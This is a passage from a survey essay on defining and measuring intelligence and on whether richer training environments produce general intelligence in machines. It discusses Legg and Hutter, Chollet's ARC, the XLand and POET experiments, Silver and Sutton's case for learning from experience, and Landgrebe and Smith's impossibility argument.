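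This looks like the reverse of defining intelligence as the capacity to solve complex problems. Legg and Hutter quote Gottfredson's version of that idea and warn that a complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one. An environment can be arbitrarily complex yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so that an agent succeeds even by doing nothing.

The example is a good reason not to give an environment extra weight merely for being complex, but it isn't a reason to give it less. The case for less weight depends on Occam's razor, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to it. Even someone who accepts the razor as a rule for guessing can doubt that it should determine how agents are scored. We expect doctors to consider common illnesses first without judging them mainly by how they treat colds.

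A possible reply is that there are far more complex environments than simple ones. It takes 256 environments with K = 10 to equal the weight of one with K = 2. Legg and Hutter measure length so that all the weights add up to at most 1. After the environments with K = 2 and K = 5, that leaves room for up to 736 with K = 10. An agent that mastered all 736 would score about .72, nearly three times A's score.

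The reply holds only for moderately complex environments, which can jointly outweigh the simple ones. Extremely complex environments can't, because the same limit means that the total weight of environments above a given complexity must shrink towards zero as that complexity rises. Legg and Hutter expect short programs to contribute by far the most to the sum.

B is also a strange agent. Nobody could prepare separately for hundreds of unrelated complex environments. An agent that did well in them would need a general way of learning, which would almost certainly work in the simplest one too. An agent C that masters all three environments scores .282. Its entire lead over A comes from complex environments, as the definition requires, but the lead is small. The measure mainly penalises narrowness. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that just records which actions have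 brought rewards.

The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but in a small example a few bits can change the scores substantially. If another language gave A's environment K = 10 and the most complex one K = 2, A would score .001 and B .281. This makes precise Chen's complaint that complexity varies with the hardware. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

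No program can compute K for every environment, so the measure is only a theoretical ideal. A tester could approximate it by sampling environments and using a version of K that also accounts for running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already done something similar for letter series in his C-Test. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter criticize the test because the test-taker only predicts and never acts.

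### Learning as the mark of intelligence: Wang and Chollet

AIXI, a mathematical ideal, has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It weighs every computable environment and every possible future before each action, and no real machine could run it. The AI researcher Pei Wang would not call AIXI intelligent, because he defines intelligence as the ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", and AIXI has unlimited computing power.

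Legg and Hutter reply that a definition of intelligence should not require limited resources. If all real systems have limited resources, the condition is superfluous, and if some machine had no such limits, it would be odd to call it unintelligent for that reason. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would even count a huge table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

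Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* uses "intelligence" only for the general ability to acquire skills, where a skill is the ability to solve a particular kind of problem. Complexity has no special role in this definition, since an animal's behaviour can be very intricate and still be instinctive. The theory covers animals, computers, groups and aliens. An alien would have evolved differently and might share none of our skills, so the sensible test would be whether it could adapt to something new. Wang also sees no strong argument that AI must pass through insect and mammal stages before reaching human intelligence.

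The AI researcher François Chollet gives the distinction between skill and intelligence a mathematical form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or by adding training data. The program OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving aside how likely the system is to succeed and how much the tester values the task, each task contributes:

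skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution supplied by neither the starting system nor the simplest program that fits the training cases. All three are fractions of the length of the shortest solution.

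Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of .6, and both start with priors of .2. The first needs one lesson, so its experience is .2 and the task contributes .6/(.2 + .2), or 1.5. The second needs the same lesson three times, so its experience is .6 and the task contributes .6/(.2 + .6), or .75.

Because everything is measured as a share of the solution's length, a long solution counts for no more than a short one. A complex task contributes nothing if its training cases give away the whole answer. This is a third position on complex problems, in which a task's weight depends on how far the solver has to go beyond what it was given, not on the task's complexity. Chollet is also warier of simplicity than Legg and Hutter. Given that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 is also true, that rule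 fails, while a longer program that stores old cases and copies the nearest one succeeds. A single case doesn't refute Occam's razor, but it shows that the simplest rule fitting past cases can discard information needed for later ones.

Chollet rejects the idea of a universal scale. All methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so a method can only be good for some range of problems. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by weighting problems unequally. Human intelligence also has a limited range. People are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. Chollet therefore measures machines on tasks that matter to humans, and wants tests to assume only what humans probably know from birth, such as that objects persist and that some things have goals.

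The formula uses shortest program lengths, so no one can compute it exactly. Chollet's practical substitute is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Efficiency needs separate attention because, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), leading models came close to human scores on the first version but with about 20 to 40 times the effort. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models that solve a task have learned its rule well enough to reuse it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the third version, which puts the solver in an unfamiliar interactive environment and compares the number of actions it takes with the number humans take.

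*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. Defining intelligence as the capacity to solve complex problems raises the same doubt about Chollet's definition, since a slow learner who eventually solves a hard problem has still shown that capacity.

### Scores that rise with difficulty or complexity

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish capability from generality, which the term "general intelligence" combines. They plot the share of problems that an agent solves at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is high if the agent solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, and low if its successes are scattered.

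Three hypothetical agents face problems spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every problem up to 5 and none above, the second solves half the problems at every level, and the third solves only those above 5. All three have a capability of 5. Generality is the reciprocal of spread, which is 0 for the first agent, 5 for the second and about 7.1 for the third, so their generality is infinite, 0.2 and about 0.14 respectively. The third agent resembles B and also comes last, but only in generality.

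Unlike the measures above, this one gives an exact figure from ordinary test results. The tester must still choose how to rate difficulty, either by features of the problem, such as its size or the memory it requires, or by how many other agents fail it. Counting failures makes the result depend on who else took the test, the circularity that Beckmann and colleagues warn about.

*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) defines the difficulty of a goal as its complexity, meaning the least information needed to achieve it completely, divided by the system's expected ability. A goal of 100 bits has a difficulty of 2 for a system with an ability of 50 and a difficulty of 1 for a system with an ability of 100. Hochberg then multiplies difficulty by actual performance and divides by ability again. If both systems succeed fully, with a performance of 1, the weaker scores 2/50, or 0.04, and the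 stronger scores 1/100, or 0.01.

That is a strange result for a measure of intelligence, since the system with half the ability gets four times the score. It seems to measure how far a system exceeds expectations. Hochberg also offers a version that replaces each system's own ability with a common benchmark, which removes the problem and makes the score rise in proportion to the goal's complexity. This version is also more practical, because Hochberg considers an individual system's ability hard or even impossible to estimate. The theory treats intelligence as a property of all systems, and even a crystal forming from scattered minerals has a minimal, purely reactive kind. Computers therefore count as intelligent, but meeting such a broad definition shows little about their abilities.

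Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, come closest to formalizing the definition of intelligence as the capacity to solve complex problems. For each level of performance on a test, they take the length of the description of the smallest system that reaches it, then average these lengths over all levels. If 100 bits are enough for any score up to 50% and higher scores need 300, the test's complexity is 200 bits. Legg and Hutter's intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward would have almost no complexity on this measure, because a trivial program gets full marks.

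An agent's AIQ rises with the complexity of the tests it does well on and with how much those tests differ, so fifty versions of the same puzzle add little. This measure would probably rank A and B in the opposite order from Legg and Hutter's, as long as the more complex environments also needed more complex solutions. Pereyda and Holder approximate the shortest descriptions because computing them exactly is impractical. They have tried the method only on simple domains, and it is not yet known whether it works for tasks like running a firm.

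### What the definitions assume

| Definition | Environment | Body | Origin | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon | Any real situation | Anything that can hold and process symbols | No condition | Gives no score |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments with limited total reward | Only channels for observations, rewards and actions | No condition | Approximation only |
| Wang | One that exceeds the system's knowledge and resources | No particular kind | No condition | Gives no score |
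| Chollet | Tasks that matter to humans | Any with a fixed set of possible inputs and outputs | No condition, but built-in knowledge lowers the score | Approximation only |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Any set of tasks with difficulty ratings | No condition | No condition | Exact, once the ratings exist |
| Hochberg | Any in which a system can move towards a goal or result | No condition | No condition | Needs an estimate of ability |
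| Pereyda and Holder | Tests that fit in finite memory and always end | No condition | No condition | Approximation only |

None of these definitions requires a living body or an evolutionary history. Chollet's comes nearest to making a system's origin matter, because it counts knowledge from evolution or from an engineer as priors. For Chollet, a program that merely encodes an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. But this rule applies to whatever any system has at the start, so a machine that learned efficiently from little would score well.

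These definitions don't by themselves settle whether non-biological systems can be intelligent, because their designers chose not to include any requirement about an agent's body or origin. A critic can say that the designers defined something other than intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for instance, reject definitions based on reward. The critic then has to explain what a system lacks if it achieves goals in as many environments as a person does.

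The environment column is easier to criticize. A test that fits in finite memory and always ends can't contain everything that might turn up in an open environment. Chollet's fixed set of inputs is less of a limitation than it sounds, because a camera can produce only finitely many different images, yet anything may appear in front of it. Legg and Hutter's sum includes every computable environment, so it includes the physical world if a computer could in principle simulate it. They argue that no known law of physics rules this out, and that even if the world were not computable, a computable approximation would be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations.

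## Training environments and general intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent on how well it does across many environments, but does not cover how an agent could come to do well in them. According to the origin claim, animals became intelligent by living in complex surroundings. Similarly, richer training environments should produce more general abilities in machines. The claim about machines is easier to test, because researchers can build two artificial environments that differ in one respect and compare what programs learn in them.

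Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly this way. Its environment was a board with fixed rules, and it could only play Go.

### Generated game levels

The simplest way to enrich a game is to add levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but badly on new ones, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Agents need fewer levels in less varied environments. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally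 Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels are enough for the tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds.

In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order and mastered the first several in most games. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) had reported much the same in four other games, where networks linked what was on the screen to actions without learning the games' general concepts.

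In many of the games, adding training levels beyond a certain number also improved agents' performance on the levels they had practised, even though they had more levels to learn in the same amount of time. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set of levels works as a curriculum, in which some levels prepare an agent for others.

But when trained on the same levels, larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while a small network of an older design learned almost nothing. The successful agents gained modest generality, since each could play new levels of only the one game it had learned.

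### Hide-and-seek

An opponent reacts to the player, unlike a generated level. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of one to three agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, while seekers received the opposite score. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

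At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before building anything.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because agents could push themselves along even with their feet off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter. This is the kind of arms race that Grisogono describes.

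Training in hide-and-seek produced less general ability than the agents' strategies suggest. Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five new tests with the same kinds of object. On three tests, they did slightly better than agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to explore for its own sake. On a test of counting boxes that had moved out of sight, they did slightly worse than the agents first trained to explore. On a test of building a shelter, they reached the same level as agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect the skills were too entangled with the rest of the game for the agents to reuse them.

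They also doubt that the game has a seventh stage. With less random layouts, even some of the six failed to appear.

### Obstacle courses that change with the learner

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that opponents are not enough if the task stays fixed. However long agents compete at Go, they will not start to write poetry or invent mathematics. POET therefore changes the environment itself. Its environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged walker that a neural network controls:

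1. The process starts with a nearly flat course and trains a walker on it.
2. Once the walker scores at least 200 (full success is 230), the program copies the course with random changes, such as wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground.
3. It keeps a new course only if the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300, which removes courses that are much too hard or too easy.
4. It trains a walker on each course and regularly tries out walkers from the other courses. If one of them does better, it takes over.

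POET solved courses that direct training could not. On three of them, the best scores from five attempts at direct training were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The directly trained walkers had learned to go forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because a fall lost them 100 points. Wang and colleagues also tried leading a walker step by step from flat ground to the target course. This often worked for the easiest target courses but not for the harder ones. When Wang and colleagues stopped POET from exchanging walkers between courses, it solved none in the hardest class.

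On flat ground, a walker had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping, and eventually learned to stand and jump. The program then moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it ended with a score of 349. The shuffling walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. The standing walker had therefore learned a skill on the more complex course that was useful on flat ground, but that training on flat ground alone had not produced.

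POET's results are good evidence that a variety of environments helps a learner find solutions. They are weaker evidence of generality, because POET pairs a walker with each course and many of its walkers are specialists. The courses are also limited, since gaps and stumps have a maximum size, and the walker's body never changes. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original still had difficulty balancing the invention of new challenges with learning to solve them.

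### Bodies from flat and varied ground

The closest thing to a controlled test of the origin claim is *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021), which evolved the bodies of simulated animals in three environments: flat ground; ground with random hills, steps and rubble; and the same varied ground with a box to push to a target. Each run started with 576 animals, which learned to move by reinforcement learning. The animals then competed in groups of four, and the winner of each contest produced a mutated copy. Offspring inherited the body but none of the learning. Each run tried about 4,000 bodies.

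Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks. Bodies from the varied ground with the box did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from varied ground without the box beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but were no better at moving objects. The differences grew when every body had only a fifth of the training time.

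No study of monkeys or crows can isolate the environment like this. However, the improvement was in the body. Bodies that evolved on varied ground were more often stable, and those that had also pushed a box used less energy on the new tasks. Gupta and colleagues call a body intelligent if it makes new tasks easier to learn. Grisogono would probably count such bodies as physical assets, not as intelligence. The benefits also depended partly on the kind of complexity. Long forward-reaching arms evolved where there was a box to push, and rubble alone did not improve object handling.

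### XLand

DeepMind (2021) set out to train agents that could play a wide range of games instead of just one. It trained them in XLand, a simulated space where the landscape, the goal and the other players vary. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) build the goals from simple relations, such as holding an object or being near it. A goal might be to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it.

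A program chose the training tasks. It compared the agent's results on each candidate task with the results of random moves, and discarded the task if the agent was already good at it or did no better than chance. The agents trained in five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. According to DeepMind's figures, quoted in *DeepMind generally capable agents emerge from open ended*, each agent in the last generation trained on 3.4 million tasks over 200 billion steps. At XLand's normal speed of 900 steps in two minutes, that is about 845 years of play.

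The final agent scored on every test task that a human could solve, but scoring required meeting the goal for only one of the 900 steps. Its results on games that the researchers designed by hand, and that were not used in training, are more informative. On a selection of these games, it achieved at least 39 percent of the best possible score without practice and at least 77 percent after 100 million steps of practice. An untrained agent given the same practice reached about 9 percent. Those 100 million steps took half an hour of computing but correspond to about five months of play, so the agent would do poorly on Chollet's measure of efficient learning.

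The agents' performance in XLand depended on the program that selected their training tasks, not only on the enormous range of tasks. When Stooke and colleagues trained agents on tasks from the same range without that program, performance fell by about 65 percent.

The agent mostly failed at things that training had left out. In one game, it had to bridge a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place it couldn't escape. In another, it had to lead a second player to a particular floor. The other player would follow it anywhere, but the agent never tested this. After half an hour's practice, it learned to lead the player there. It did solve one problem that its training worlds had ruled out, which was reaching a ledge with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it.

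Agents trained in XLand learned skills more general than those needed for a single game. But every new game was a new arrangement of the same kinds of objects, which came in three colours and four shapes.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how common it is for an environment to lead a learning program to general intelligence. Many environments would do so under what he calls the easy paths hypothesis, but few would under the hard paths hypothesis, even among complex environments that combine many separate tasks. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he describes a view of general intelligence close to Legg and Hutter's definition.

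The word "path" refers to the route training takes through a neural network's possible settings. Each setting can be pictured as a point in a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors, and training moves the network downhill. For an environment to produce general intelligence, generally intelligent networks must lie lower than narrow ones, and training must be able to reach them without getting stuck in a hollow on the way. POET's frozen walkers were stuck in such a hollow because their first clumsy attempts to jump the gap would have ended in a fall, even though a successful jump would have earned far more points.

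Ngo argues for hard paths mainly from the history of AI. Researchers once expected chess to require general intelligence, and later thought something similar about other games. Each time, training produced a program that was superb at the game but useless elsewhere. This isn't surprising, since training rewards a program for the tasks it is given and doesn't directly reward it for coping with new ones.

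He also lists features of our ancestors' lives that may have pushed them towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If general intelligence required most of these together, designing artificial environments to produce it will be hard, because designers don't know which features mattered and some would be difficult to simulate. Even the best video games don't let a player handle objects as freely as a child handles real ones.

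Ngo proposes a thought experiment to separate the role of the environment from the weight and energy use of a large brain. An animal species gets as many neurons as humans have, but its brain weighs no more than before and uses no energy. Its body stays the same while its brain evolves for a hundred million years without human interference. Ngo asks how many species would end up doing advanced mathematics or discovering scientific laws.

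Ngo expects that most would not. Many animals are too solitary to need language, and others couldn't use complex tools or would soon exploit their neighbours so well that more intelligence wouldn't help. In the simple model of flexible behaviour, the thought experiment sets the penalty for flexibility to zero. Flexibility is then beneficial more often, but the cues must still be reliable enough for it to beat a fixed habit. The argument's weakness is that it rests on a guess about how the experiment would turn out, and someone who thinks intelligence is nearly always useful will guess differently.

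POET's results give some support to both sides. Direct training failed, and so did a sensible-looking curriculum, as the hard paths hypothesis would predict. But a fairly simple program found training paths that worked, without anyone knowing them in advance.

### What our own existence shows

One objection to hard paths is that our ancestors' environment produced general intelligence without anyone designing it to. Ngo replies that this is a selection effect, because any being with the general intelligence to ask whether its environment was enough will find that it was.

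Suppose that a planet with animals has a one-in-two chance of producing a generally intelligent species on one hypothesis and a one-in-a-million chance on another. If there are many billions of such planets, generally intelligent species will almost certainly exist on either hypothesis, and each will find that its own environment was sufficient to produce it. The fact that our environment produced general intelligence therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis. It proves that suitable environments are possible, but not that they are common. Some arguments for machine intelligence, including David Chalmers's evolutionary argument, require only that they be possible.

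This reasoning has a disputed step. Some philosophers hold that we should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies, a rule called the self-indication assumption. In the example, that would favour the easy hypothesis by 500,000 to 1. Critics object that the rule would favour any theory that predicted more observers, almost regardless of other evidence.

Evidence from other species depends less on our own existence, since humans would be here even if crows and octopuses had never learned to solve problems. Their abilities suggest that environments often reward some flexible problem solving, though neither animal comes close to human generality. Ngo warns that this evidence still isn't fully independent, because all animals share ancestors and the same way of storing genes, and this common inheritance could include some feature that general intelligence requires.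 The fact that elephants never developed science also proves little, because whichever species did so first would see that the others had not.

### Other agents, larger networks and GPT-3

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a suitable environment would be easier to build than the complexity of nature suggests. He argues that nearly all of the complexity that mattered to our ancestors came from other organisms, and in a simulation of evolution this would arise from the creatures' interactions without being designed separately. The exact physics matters much less. An arbitrary complicated rule for how materials break would work as well as real chemistry until the creatures began to develop technology, and by then they would already be intelligent.

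Hide-and-seek fits the first part of this view. A few boxes and two ramps were enough for six rounds of invention because the opponents kept improving, but the boxes and ramps apparently allowed no more than six. Other agents seem to help reveal what is possible in an environment without adding many new possibilities, at least until they can make new things. Wang and colleagues make the same point about Go. Similarly, in González-Forero's model of brain growth, arms races between rivals mattered less than the challenge of finding food.

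Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, doubted that environments were holding the field back at all. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a simulator. Nor did a shortage of Atari games explain why researchers struggled to build a single agent for all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, or too little variety in Procgen's levels explain why agents did badly at it. Procgen's results partly support Gwern's view, since larger networks did better on the same levels.

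Ngo answered that these examples don't address his question, because an environment can be too hard for current programs to master and still be the wrong one for producing general intelligence. He suggested imagining that researchers suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years ahead of their time. If they wouldn't know what to train on, environments would be the bottleneck, though they might not be yet.

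GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, brought the two sides of this discussion closer together. It learned to do many things by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, a task that nobody had designed as a path to general intelligence. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he now thought it more likely that designing a suitable environment wouldn't be too hard, and that he therefore expected general AI sooner. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, but he still found it plausible that progress from training on language alone would level off before models could reason. Later models do reason, but developers have trained them by reinforcement learning as well as on text, so their success doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

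### Human text as an environment

Text is an odd environment because a language model learning to predict it takes in information without changing anything. But text is richer than any of the simulated worlds above. XLand's designers had to choose every shape and colour, whereas text mentions nearly everything people have found worth writing about, including how to run a firm, why a marriage failed and what happened when a chemist mixed two compounds. Learning something about firms, marriages or chemicals helps a model predict the next line of such an account.

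Training on text also avoids a problem that evolution had to solve. Language is useful only among others who already use it, and the abilities that a technological society rewards have little value before such a society exists. This may be one reason why evolution took so long to produce human intelligence. A model trained on human writing learns from a society that already has both language and technology. It is also exposed indirectly to the complexity that Christiano considers most important, since most writing is about other people or addressed to them.

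Text omits some knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip an egg. A more basic limitation is that a reader can't choose what to try next. In the earlier MicroDYN example, a single trial with both inputs set to 1 couldn't show which input caused which change. A person at the controls could run more trials to find out, but a reader with a record of only that trial couldn't. If the record includes separate trials of each input, a reader can learn the rules just as well as the person who ran them. Text therefore contains a great deal about causes, but only where somebody has already done the right experiment and reported it.

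NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* describes a video that Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, uses to illustrate learning from experience. In the video, an infant crawls around and examines toys, producing new knowledge by interacting with the world. A model trained only on human text and images does not do this.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton divide the recent history of AI into periods. In the era of simulation, agents learned by reinforcement in games and similar settings. They discovered things that no human had taught them, but they did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. In the era of human data, the shift to language models brought breadth, but agents lost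 the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton want to combine the strengths of both eras by having agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives two reasons why human data won't be enough. First, developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. Second, text can't contain what nobody has discovered. In their example, a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

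The example is more persuasive about new facts than about reasoning. Today's text includes the methods people used to correct their earlier mistakes, and a model that combined the knowledge of thousands of specialists could notice things that none of them had. But it would still need someone to do an experiment whenever the existing evidence fitted two theories equally well.

Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. Many language models have learned from people who judge an answer without seeing its consequences. A cook who only reads an unusual cake recipe may give it a low mark, even if the cake would be delicious. If the reward depends on whether people enjoy the cake, the model can discover recipes that the cook would have rejected. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded, and their examples include exam results, heart rate, energy use and the measured strength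 of a material. A user would set a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a separate network would select which measurements determine the reward, adjusting the selection according to how satisfied the user reported being.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that worked in a purely digital environment. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A grounded reward can therefore come from a digital environment, as long as something other than human opinion decides whether an attempt succeeded. The same is true in programming, where Silver and Sutton note that models increasingly learn to write code by running it and learning from the results. AlphaProof is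 a less clear case of experience replacing human data, because it began with human proofs.

Mathematics and programming are unusually well suited to this approach because a computer can make any number of attempts and check each one immediately. An agent that gives health advice would have to wait months to learn whether its advice had worked. Silver and Sutton suggest that such an agent could learn a model of the world, use it to predict the effects of its advice, and correct the model as results arrived.

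Silver had already argued for a stronger form of the idea in *Reward is enough* (2021), claiming that maximising different rewards in different environments could produce the various forms of intelligence found in nature, such as echolocation in bats, whale song and tool use in chimpanzees. Silver and Sutton repeat the argument that even a simple goal may demand many skills if the environment is complex enough. Ngo could accept the animal examples but respond that a bat's environment produced a remarkable ability, not a general one.

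Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on this approach. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that the company raised about a billion dollars in its first round of funding.

### Generated worlds and the problem of measuring transfer

Agents need many environments to learn from experience on a large scale, and software can generate them. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces an interactive 3D scene from a written description, so nobody has to list the objects in advance as XLand's designers did. But an agent in such a scene learns how the generator behaves, which may differ from how the real world behaves. The seekers in the hide-and-seek experiment learned to ride boxes because of a quirk in the simulation, and Baker and colleagues found that agents were very good at exploiting small errors of this kind.

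Google DeepMind has also built SIMA 2, an agent based on its Gemini language model that follows goals in several commercial video games and has acted in worlds generated by Genie 3. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius, who calls the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. He describes playing in real time from the picture alone as "hard mode". He is open-minded about whether the skills will help robots, and notes that the real world is harder than video games in some ways and easier in others.

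It is difficult to tell which environment produced the abilities of an agent of this kind. If SIMA 2 copes with a game it has never played, the ability may come from practice in other games or from what Gemini had already learned from text, such as that keys open doors and axes cut down trees. In XLand, the effects of practice could be separated from those of prior training because agents started untrained. For an agent built on a language model, the equivalent test compares the same model with and without practice in other games, on a game that neither version has encountered and that nobody has described in writing.

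## The argument that computers cannot cope with open environments, 1972 to 2026

The agents in these training experiments encountered only situations that their designers' software could produce. An older criticism is that computers succeed only in such closed environments. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized programs that, like the General Problem Solver, apply explicit rules to symbols. Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, he argued that people deal with the world mostly through practical familiarity, and that little of their thinking takes a logical form.

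The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related complaint in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He wanted robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive, as insects do. But he believed that machines could manage this, and proposed that a robot should keep looking at the world instead of maintaining a detailed internal model of it.

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith turned the complaint into a claim about mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, argue that nobody can build a machine with even the intelligence of an ant, let alone that of a human. They borrow Brooks's definition because it asks for so little, and they reject reward-based measures such as Legg and Hutter's as too weak to describe an insect. Their argument has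 four premises:

1. An intelligent agent must be able to cope with an open environment.
2. Open environments consist of complex systems.
3. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically.
4. To build a machine that copes with an environment, engineers need a mathematical model of that environment.

If all four are true, nobody can build an intelligent machine. This is a restriction claim, and it would apply even to a machine with a body. A self-driving car is an agent in Landgrebe and Smith's sense because it senses an open environment and acts in it, whereas a driverless airport train confined to its track is not an agent.

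### Variables, samples and context

Landgrebe and Smith call machines "logic systems", meaning systems that existing mathematics can describe almost exactly. Cars, phones and neural networks are logic systems, and so is the solar system if we consider only gravity. Organisms, weather and conversations are complex systems. The two kinds differ in three ways.

One difference is whether the list of variables stays the same. A system's phase space is the set of all states its variables allow. In chess, the variables include which piece stands on each of 64 squares, and the number of squares never changes. But a child who learns to swim or play tag can do new things with other children, so a description of the child needs new variables, which a model based on the old list can't represent.

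Another question is whether a sample of past behaviour is representative. A long enough record of an ergodic system is, because the system spends time in each part of its phase space in proportion to the size of that part, as the pistons of a steam engine do. Children in a playground also form patterns, but these can change at any moment for any number of reasons. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of such behaviour is representative, so machine learning has no suitable data to learn from.

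The last difference is dependence on context. A car works the same way in any town, as long as there is air for the engine and fairly even ground. A housefly behaves erratically when trapped behind a window pane, and some animals change their behaviour when they move to a different habitat.

These contrasts are real, but the conclusion about samples does not follow from them. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. So the process isn't ergodic, and a record of one urn, however long, does not show where the share will settle in another. Yet the odds for the next draw from the same urn are easy to calculate. After ten draws, eight of them red, the urn contains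 nine red balls and three blue ones, so the chance that the next ball is red is exactly 75 percent.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the urn follows a fixed rule, while a playground doesn't. That is fair, but their argument then depends mostly on the changing list of variables. A new variable in the world need not be a new variable in the agent's senses. A person seeing a bicycle for the first time uses the same retinal cells as before, and an unfamiliar vehicle reaches a car's computer as a new pattern in the same camera pixels. The computer may be unable to name the vehicle and still detect that a large object is moving into the car's lane.

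### Whether coping requires a model

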